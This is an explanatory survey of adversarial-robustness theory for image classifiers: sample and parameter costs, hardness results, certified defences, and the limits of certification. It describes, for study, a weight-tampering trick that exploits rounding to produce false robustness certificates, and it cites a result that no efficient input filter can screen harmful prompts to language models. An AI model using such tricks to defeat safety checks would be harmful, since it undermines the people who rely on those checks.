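An ℓ∞ adversary, who can change each coordinate by up to ε, can make the noise add up too by moving every coordinate against its weight. This lowers the score of a correctly classified input by about 0.8εσd. A typical score is d, so the classifier fails once ε exceeds about 1.25/σ. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the learner needs about ε²σ² examples, or on the order of ε²√d at the highest noise level. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many are enough for any ε up to 1/4.

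No other method can do much better, because every learning algorithm has a robust error rate of about one half when n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. Suppose that θ is a random Gaussian vector and that the adversary computes the best estimate of θ from the learner's examples. With so few examples, every coordinate of the estimate is almost certainly smaller than ε, so the adversary can subtract the estimate from inputs of the positive class and add it to inputs of the negative class. The two classes then have the same distribution to anyone who has seen only those examples.

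A robust classifier exists throughout, because using θ as the weights gives a robust error that shrinks to zero as d grows. Finding it takes only a modest amount of extra data. For ε = 1/4 and d = 150,528, ε²√d is about 24, so, ignoring constants, the learner needs about 24 examples instead of one.

Bubeck and colleagues argue that the amount of data is generally not the main obstacle. Suppose a list of N classifiers includes a robust one for every task in some family. A learner can test every classifier on the training data and keep the one with the fewest robust errors. The number of examples this takes grows only with log N. For the Gaussian clouds, N is essentially 2^d, so about d examples are enough, but testing 2^d classifiers takes far too long.

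The gap also depends on the kind of data. In another model that Schmidt and colleagues study, every coordinate is either 1 or −1, much like the nearly black-and-white pixels of handwritten digits. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values, small changes disappear and one example is again enough.

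Their experiments from 2018 show a similar contrast. An adversarially trained network correctly labelled about 90% of attacked MNIST test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but correctly labelled only 47% of attacked test images. A shortage of data would produce this gap between training and test accuracy, but the gap alone doesn't show that more data would close it.

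*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result of Schmidt and colleagues, who chose a distribution for which ordinary learning is exceptionally easy. The 2026 theorem compares guarantees that must hold for every distribution, and for the worst distribution, even ordinary learning of a linear classifier takes a number of examples proportional to d.

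A method that learns from few examples can still need a great deal of computing. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) describes an earlier general method that makes up to about n^v calls to a routine for fitting attacked data, where n is the number of examples and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the available classifiers are. With 1,000 examples and v = 10, that is up to about 10³⁰ calls. The paper instead analyses bagging, which trains classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions by voting.

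### A cost that remains when the distribution is known

Some of the cost of robustness has nothing to do with learning. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, consider inputs that fill a d-dimensional cube and have labels that are partly random. They compare a classifier's robust risk with the lowest possible *ordinary* risk, and call the difference the adversarial excess risk. Up to constants, the lowest excess risk that a learner can guarantee from n examples is

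n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

Here β measures how smoothly the probability of each label varies across the cube, and α measures how rarely an input has nearly equal chances of either label. The formula assumes the same smoothness in every direction and αβ < 1. If the smoothness varies by direction, the roughest direction determines the second term.

The first term is the usual error from learning with limited data. The second doesn't depend on n, and Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that in the worst case it remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. For d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 0.03. The first term falls to the same size at about 1,000 examples, and more data helps little after that.

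The second term comes from small regions where the likelier label differs from the one around them. If the classifier gives such a region its own label, inputs within ε of the region's edge are vulnerable. If the classifier ignores the region, it gives the less likely label to everything inside. Both choices add error under attack, but ignoring the region adds less when it is small, and separating it adds less when it is large.

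This result assumes that the data density is above some positive minimum everywhere in the cube, so there are always inputs on both sides of a boundary. Separated classes would violate that assumption. Part of the difficulty also comes from the corrupted-instance definition, because the more likely label can change within the perturbation budget.

For photographs, the first term would be a far worse problem. With d = 3,072, β = 1 and α = 1/2, halving it takes about 10⁶¹⁷ times as many examples. The same term applies to ordinary learning, yet networks learn to classify photographs, so photographs must have structure that this worst-case theory leaves out.

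### The cost in parameters

A network may also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that if a function with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant L must be at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. In the simplest case, each label is a coin flip between −1 and 1, and the function has to match every label exactly. The argument then runs as follows:

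1. Fix one function f before seeing the data. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, f(x) differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. The values −1 and 1 are 2 apart, so at least one of them is at least 1 away from the average. A random input therefore gets that value with a probability of order exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants.
2. About half of the n examples need that value. The probability that f fits them all is of order exp(−nd/L²).
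3. With N functions to choose from, the probability that any of them fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless log N is at least of order nd/L².
4. Rounding the p parameters to a fine grid turns the infinite family of functions into a finite list, with log N roughly proportional to p. So p must be at least of order nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the law gives these values for inputs scaled to a typical length of 1:

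| Parameters | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (one per image) | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1.0 |

Fitting the data smoothly thus takes about d times as many parameters as there are examples. That many are also enough for data such as random points on a sphere, which are far enough apart that a function can have a separate gentle bump around each one. Storing the positions and labels of all n points takes n(d + 1) numbers.

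The proved constants are much weaker. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with explicit constants. For a function with 60,000 parameters on data the size of MNIST, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.03. Two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.41 apart, so any function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other needs a constant of about 1.41. The law describes how the required constant scales with n, d and p, but at this size the proved bound is too small to rule out any such function.

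### What the law assumes

The law requires noisy labels and a function that fits the training data more closely than the noise level, which means it has memorised some of the noise. Without noise, a smooth function with few parameters might fit perfectly, like the rule that separates two spheres by measuring length. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the law.

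The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry or be a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do. Peter shows that the full law holds under the weaker assumption of exponential tails if the network isn't too large compared with n. For much larger networks, the guaranteed constant falls to order n√d/p, which would allow a smooth fit with about n√d parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, covers any bounded data, but its bound of order √(n/p) lacks the factor of √d. The measurements of CIFAR-10 showed very little concentration at ordinary budgets, so it is doubtful that the full law applies to photographs.

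The law of robustness assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate it. For two-layer networks, Shmalo (2026) proves in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that the law holds even with unbounded weights, at least for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU and for Gaussian or spherical data. The output of such a network bends along flat surfaces, and bends along different surfaces can't cancel, so a sharp bend always gives the network a large Lipschitz constant. A smooth fit therefore takes about one neuron per example, up to a logarithmic factor.

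Bubeck and Sellke also compare their law with real networks. The comparison is rough, and they call it highly speculative. They replace the number of pixels in an MNIST image with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. The law then requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

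Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained networks in 2021 had 10⁸ to 10⁹, which would explain why nobody had found a robust one. But they assume an effective dimension in the thousands, and they also cite a measurement of about 40. With that figure, the estimate falls below 10⁹ parameters, and the networks of 2021 were already large enough.

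### Why a large Lipschitz constant is not an adversarial example

A function's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any data. Suppose 2% of training labels are wrong. A function can fit them by being almost flat everywhere except for a narrow spike at each mislabelled input. The spikes make the Lipschitz constant large, but a new input is vulnerable only if it falls near one. In high dimensions this almost never happens, because random inputs are far from one another.

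Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even when its average squared gradient is exponentially small. A typical input then lies where the function is almost flat, although the law still requires it to be steep somewhere. A small Lipschitz constant would guarantee robustness, so the law shows when that guarantee is unavailable, but it doesn't show that typical inputs have adversarial examples.

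Having enough parameters doesn't ensure robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on models that use random features and have only their last layer trained. By their measure of sensitivity, these models stay fragile no matter how large they are.

### The cost in computing time

Bubeck and colleagues built a task for which a robust classifier exists and about d examples are enough to identify it, but statistical-query algorithms take exponentially long to find it. This large class includes gradient descent and many other standard methods. A statistical-query algorithm requests the average of some function over all inputs and labels and receives an answer correct to within a stated precision, without ever looking at individual examples.

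The construction starts with two distributions over a single number. Both match a standard Gaussian in mean, variance and many higher moments. But each puts nearly all its probability close to its own set of evenly spaced values, and the regions around the two sets alternate with gaps between them.

Bubeck and colleagues then hide the combs along a few secret directions in d-dimensional space. Inputs in one class follow the first comb along these directions, and inputs in the other class follow the second. In every other direction, both classes are Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by measuring it along them and checking which comb it fits. This classifier is robust because small changes don't move an input from one comb to the other.

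The data look like Gaussian noise to an algorithm that doesn't know the secret directions. There are exponentially many possible sets of directions, all nearly at right angles to one another, and each query can rule out only a tiny fraction of them. The algorithm therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

So far the task is hard even without an adversary. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can read the label from this coordinate, but an adversary with a budget above ρ can erase the difference, which leaves the original hard problem.

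The task is very artificial, because all of its easy accuracy comes from a single coordinate that reveals the label, and all of its robust information is hidden from methods that average over examples. The guaranteed robustness is also small compared with the inputs, since it grows more slowly than √(log d) while their length grows like √d. The lower bound doesn't formally cover methods that use individual examples, such as nearest neighbours, although Bubeck and colleagues expect these to fail too. They leave open whether any natural distribution is hard in the same way, though human vision is some evidence that natural images are not.

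*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces the restriction to statistical queries with a cryptographic assumption. One class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator that uses the product of two secret primes. If the assumption holds, no efficient learner can tell the classes apart, but someone who knows the primes can. Strings from the generator are so rare that the two classes remain distinguishable in principle even after an adversary changes a constant fraction of the bits.

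The paper also states that someone who knows the primes can compute a robust classifier quickly, but the short proof of this claim has a gap. The fast test relies on a starting value stored in a small part of the input, and the adversary's budget is large enough to alter that entire part. Encoding the value with an error-correcting code would repair the construction.

The same paper adds a case in which even knowing the robust classifier doesn't help. With an ordinary generator that has no secret key, a robust classifier exists as a mathematical function, but no efficient program computes it.

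Robust learning isn't always harder than ordinary learning. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025), by Lange and Vasilyan, gives an algorithm for data from a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian. The classifier it produces comes within γ of the best linear classifier's accuracy and keeps most inputs away from its boundary. The running time is about d^(1/γ²), ignoring logarithms in the exponent, which matches that of the best known non-robust method. For γ = 0.1 the exponent is around 100, so neither the robust nor the non-robust method is practical at that accuracy. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) extends the comparison from linear classifiers to any classifier that has few inputs near its boundary at every scale.

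Computational limits also affect defences for language models. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no efficient input filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Accuracy against robustness

A classifier may have to give up some ordinary accuracy to be robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a task where this is unavoidable, even with unlimited data and computing time. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the true label (1 or −1) 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each equal to the label times 3/√d, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

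Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy. But an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d can shift all of them to look exactly like those of the other class. For d = 150,528, each shift is only about 1.5% of a standard deviation.

Some inputs have a strong feature of 1 but weak features that look like those of class −1. Without an attack, these inputs come from the 5% of class −1 whose strong feature is misleading. An attack can also produce them from the 95% of class 1 whose strong feature is correct. The right answer for these inputs is therefore −1 without an attack but 1 under attack. Since 95% is 19 times 5%, a classifier's robust accuracy can be at most 19 times its ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary and robust accuracy.

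The conflict can be far milder. In the one-dimensional setting of Zhang, Peng and Yang with β = 1, α = 1/2 and a budget of n^(−1/2), a learner required to achieve the best ordinary error rate has a robust excess risk of order n^(−1/3), while n^(−3/8) is possible without that requirement. The ratio is n^(1/24), or about 1.8 for a million examples, and both risks go to zero as n grows.

Yang and colleagues reply that the example of Tsipras and colleagues depends on overlapping classes. Its Gaussian noise is unbounded, so inputs from the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. The example also requires the budget ε to be at least the distance between the class averages of each weak feature. When classes are more than 2ε apart, the data don't force a trade-off.

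In practice, there is a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. In 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered test images from 93.8% to 83.5%, while raising accuracy on attacked ones from 0% to 43.5%. The same network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, so most of its failures on attacked test images came from poor generalisation. Another explanation, from Tsipras and colleagues, is that networks may owe some of their ordinary accuracy to brittle features, which robust training stops them from using. This is compatible with separated classes.

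Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Adding dropout to one robust training method raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the original network had not reached whatever limit the data impose, so at least part of its lost accuracy came from how it was trained.

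## Can it be proven that an input has no adversarial example?

Yes, this can be proven for a fixed network, input and budget. The proof, called a certificate, shows that the classifier assigns the same label to every point within the budget around that input. A certificate applies to a classifier that someone has already built, whereas the limits on learning concern how hard it is to find a robust one.

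### Why a program can always settle it

A question is decidable if some program always halts with the correct answer. Whether a digital image has an adversarial example within a given budget is decidable, because the image has only finitely many neighbours. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take at most 17 levels, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered images. A program could run the network on all of them. This would take impractically long, but it would eventually finish for any network that always gives an answer. No procedure can answer such questions for all computer programs, because some programs run forever.

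ReLU networks allow a better method, which also covers inputs that can take any real value. A neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and the inputs that produce this pattern form a region with flat sides. An ℓ∞ budget only adds flat sides. Finding the point in such a region where the correct label has its smallest lead is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly and fairly quickly. A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so we can determine whether an adversarial example exists by solving finitely many linear programs.

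Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), f = 0.5 − h₁ − h₂.

It answers "similar" if f is positive and "different" otherwise. At the input (0.6, 0.5), f is 0.4, so the answer is "similar". Suppose an adversary can change each number by up to 0.15. Then x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.75, x₂ lies between 0.35 and 0.65, and there are four patterns to check:

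| Neurons on | Inputs with this pattern | Formula for f | Lowest value of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | x₁ > x₂ | 0.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.1, at (0.75, 0.35) |
| Second only | x₂ > x₁ | 0.5 − x₂ + x₁ | 0.3, at (0.45, 0.65) |
| Neither | x₁ = x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | None | – | – |

The lowest value of f within a budget of 0.15 is positive, so this input has no adversarial example at that budget. At a budget of 0.25, f falls to −0.1 at (0.85, 0.25), which is an adversarial example. The label doesn't change at any budget below 0.2.

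### The price of an exact answer

Three hundred neurons can have up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of them. They first compute a quick-to-compute lower bound on the correct label's lead over the other labels, valid for every allowed input. If the bound is positive, no adversarial example exists among those inputs. Otherwise they split the problem in two, with some neuron on in one half and off in the other, and repeat the process on each half. In the worst case this still takes exponential time.

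Nobody expects to find a method that can quickly decide, for every network, whether an input has an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits Katz and colleagues with a 2017 proof that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed adversarial example is easy to check by running the network on it, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can ever be true, because neurons can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, max(0, x + y − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, and extra neurons can penalise values in between. A method that was fast on every network would therefore quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

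NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and how hard a particular network is to verify depends heavily on how it was trained. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network classified 42% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, but an exact verifier with a time limit of 1,000 seconds could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images. At a budget of 2/255, the corresponding network classified 72% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier again could not prove robustness for any of the first ten.

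Melis and colleagues then trained a second network of the same design to be easier to verify. One part of its training rewards it for giving attacked images the same scores that the first network gives the originals. The other part uses interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately. In the toy network at a budget of 0.15, h₁ is at most 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so the interval lower bound on f is −0.1. The true minimum is 0.1, because the two neurons are never on together, but interval bounds don't account for this. Training can reduce this gap between the bound and the true minimum. At 8/255, the second network withstood AutoAttack on 36.7% of test images, and the verifier certified 35.8%, nearly all of those that the attacks failed to break. However, ordinary accuracy fell from 73.6% to 53.7%.

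### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A cheaper route is to build a network whose scores can't change quickly. Suppose the list of scores has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, and let the margin be the winning score minus the runner-up. The label then holds for every change shorter than

margin / (√2·L).

A change of length r moves the list of scores by at most L·r. The gap between the top two scores shrinks fastest when the highest falls and the second-highest rises by the same amount, so it shrinks by at most √2·L·r. If both distances are measured in ℓ∞, the factor is 2 instead of √2. A certificate therefore takes no more computation than running the network once.

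It is hard to bound L without greatly overestimating it. Multiplying the constants of the layers always gives a valid upper bound. In the toy network these constants are 2 and √2, so the product is about 2.83. With a single score, no extra √2 is needed, and the certified ℓ2 distance is 0.4/2.83, or 0.14. This is half the true distance to the boundary, which is 0.28. In a network with many layers, the overestimates multiply, and the certified distance can be a much smaller fraction of the true one.

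A large margin guarantees little unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known to be small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, yet there was an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For a Lipschitz-bounded network, the certificate ruled out adversarial examples within a distance of 0.24.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid most of the loss by keeping every weight matrix orthogonal during training, so that each matrix preserves lengths. They also prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly flip its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with shifts and mix the channels using orthogonal matrices. Their largest network has two billion parameters. On 400 ImageNet classes,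 quadrupling the width of the layers raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's argument that smooth functions need many parameters, though it doesn't test their law.

Other proved limits concern particular components. Brau and colleagues explain that a plain stack of norm-limited ReLU layers can't represent the absolute value function without losing some of its slope. Adding shortcut connections between layers removes this obstacle, at least for functions with one output. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to convolutional networks. These limits don't rule out Lipschitz-bounded classifiers in general, since Yang and colleagues' nearest-class construction provides one for separated classes.

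### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier keeps its label within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

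a formula that Brau and colleagues credit to Cohen and colleagues (2019). If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

Half-spaces are the worst case here, as they were in the theorems about Gaussian data. Moving the input by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies. The winning label's probability falls most if its region is a half-space facing directly away from the move, and even then it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). Similarly, the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two bounds meet when r = R. A classifier made of half-spaces attains both bounds, so R is the largest distance one can guarantee from p_A and p_B alone.

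Sampling also limits the certified distance. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a distance of about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this only to about 4.3σ. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong.

Guarantees in ℓ2 distance convert poorly to ℓ∞. On a photograph with 150,528 values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1. To cover them all using 100,000 noisy copies, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, which is enough to hide the picture.

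### When the computer rounds its numbers

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round the result of nearly every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computed without rounding and whose code had been formally proven correct, on networks that ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. He found false certificates, in which the network changed its label within the certified distance, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search on three normally trained networks at standard budgets found no altered images that refuted a certificate.

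An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then subtracted the effect in the next layer. The two steps essentially cancel in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. An attack refuted 24 of these certificates. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

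A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead bounds the total rounding error across all allowed inputs and requires the margin to exceed this bound as well. This invalidated few certificates on most of the networks tested.

Software errors can matter more than rounding. According to Brau and colleagues, an earlier certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, although attacks could find adversarial examples within that distance. A common method for estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified distance too large. Brau and colleagues also warn that because LipNeXt uses low-precision numbers, its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

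### How much can be certified today

The table gives recent results for certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and that have a certificate at the stated budget.

| Data | Budget | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.4% | SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded design |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | 81.7% | LipNeXt |
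| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | 55.8% | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 41.2% | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 22.4% | LipNeXt |

The SortNet figure comes from the comparison by Melis and colleagues. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are hard to compare by eye. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of 0.42 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 2/255.

Methods that use random noise can certify larger distances if users accept a small chance of error. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, the best among the methods it compares but possibly not the best overall. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that methods using diffusion models, which can remove noise from images, certify more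 on ImageNet than its own method but take 9 to 12 times as long.

A single certificate for a correctly labelled photograph refutes the claim that every input of every classifier has an adversarial example in the prediction-change or corrupted-instance sense. Thousands of certificates can also test the assumptions of the geometric theorems. Shafahi and colleagues' cube theorem implies that, for a class with peak density 2, at least 98.6% of images are misclassified or vulnerable at an ℓ2 budget of 1. LipNeXt is correct and certified on 22.4% of ImageNet at that budget, so if the test images are representative, the average peak density of an ImageNet class must be above 30. This bound requires no direct estimate of the density of photographs.

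But a certificate covers one image at a time. High certified accuracy on a test set supports a statistical estimate for similar images, not a guarantee for every photograph a camera might take. A certificate also doesn't cover rotations, changes of lighting or other alterations outside the budget. A network can even have a certificate for a wrong answer, because the certificate proves only that the label is stable.

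### What the strongest attacks leave standing

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, because some images may be safe even though no one can prove it. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a better attack may fool the network on more images. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, measures accuracy under AutoAttack and attacks designed for particular defences.

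*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the ranking's 186 defended networks, which date from 2024 or earlier, so better ones may exist. The best CIFAR-10 result at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was 75.28%, almost twice the best certified figure in the table. The leading CIFAR-10 network labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended network. On ImageNet, the best result was 62.12% at 4/255.

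That leading network uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. Because this might merely hide useful information from an attacker, the paper also presents an attack designed to account for it. On a smaller network, accuracy under the strongest attack tried was 55.3% with the technique and 51.6% without it. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the technique helps.

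### Why progress on CIFAR-10 may stop near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more data could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial images. The images came from seven generator settings of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack, including

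loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as networks and datasets grow, but E remains. Both B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images. Even with perfect images and unlimited computing, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%.

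The formulas implied that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many parameters beat it using the same amount of training computation, with 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. The researchers' best network reached 73.71%, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

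Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 also labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on these images than on the originals. If they labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of something else. Most of the others were too ambiguous to label. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

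The human figure is rough because it comes from only three people, all from the team, and assumes that they would make no mistakes on most of the test. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and Gaziv and colleagues' experiments suggest that changes designed to fool people could cause more human errors. The predicted plateau is an extrapolation across about nine orders of magnitude of computing, for one training method and one family of networks.

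Bartoldson and colleagues go too far in concluding that perfect robustness on this test is impossible. Yang and colleagues measured gaps between CIFAR-10 training images that are large enough for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest stored image to withstand every allowed attack on those images. If the test images are similarly spaced, storing them would give a perfect score on the test. But any classifier with a perfect score would disagree with people about some attacked images, because it would have to keep calling an image a horse, for example, after the attack had made people see a different animal.

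## What would Gödel's theorem need in order to apply to a classifier?

Gödel's theorem would need inputs that can run the classifier and whose true labels depend on its answer. Photographs meet neither condition, but some computer programs meet both. For those programs, the reasoning behind the theorem produces an adversarial example.

### What Gödel, Turing and Rice proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a program to check any proof. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that every consistent formal system that includes some basic arithmetic of whole numbers can neither prove nor disprove some statement about whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Seven simple axioms about counting, adding and multiplying provide enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

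Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G for which F can prove that G is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists. By the equivalence, it could then prove not-G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true. Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency to show that F can't disprove G either. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

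The sentence G is unprovable only in the system F. Another system can prove it, if only by taking G as an axiom. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some truths can't be proved at all, though people often misread it that way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

The condition about whole numbers also matters, because Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete, meaning that it proves or disproves every statement in its language. A ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares numbers, so this theory can express the claim that a given network changes its label within a given distance of a given input. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such claims, and an exact verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

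Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) derives a version of Gödel's theorem from this. Suppose a formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and suppose that whenever a program runs forever, the system can prove that it does. Then one could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching for a proof that it never stops, since either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. Because the halting problem can't be solved, some program must run forever without the system being able to prove it.

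Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none has. The proof starts with a property that some program A has and that a program stuck in an endless loop lacks. For any given program and input, we can build a new program that first runs the given program on that input and, if it halts, behaves like A. The new program has the property exactly when the given program halts on that input, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem. If a program stuck in an endless loop has the property, the same argument works with a program A that lacks it.

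Robustness is one of these properties, so the exact verification that works for neural networks can't work for every program.

### Chaitin's limit on proofs of complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity. The result of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible results.

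Gregory Chaitin proved that every sound formal system has a limit beyond which it can't prove that any string is complex. For n above that limit, it proves no statement of the form "this string has complexity greater than n". Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, gives a short proof:

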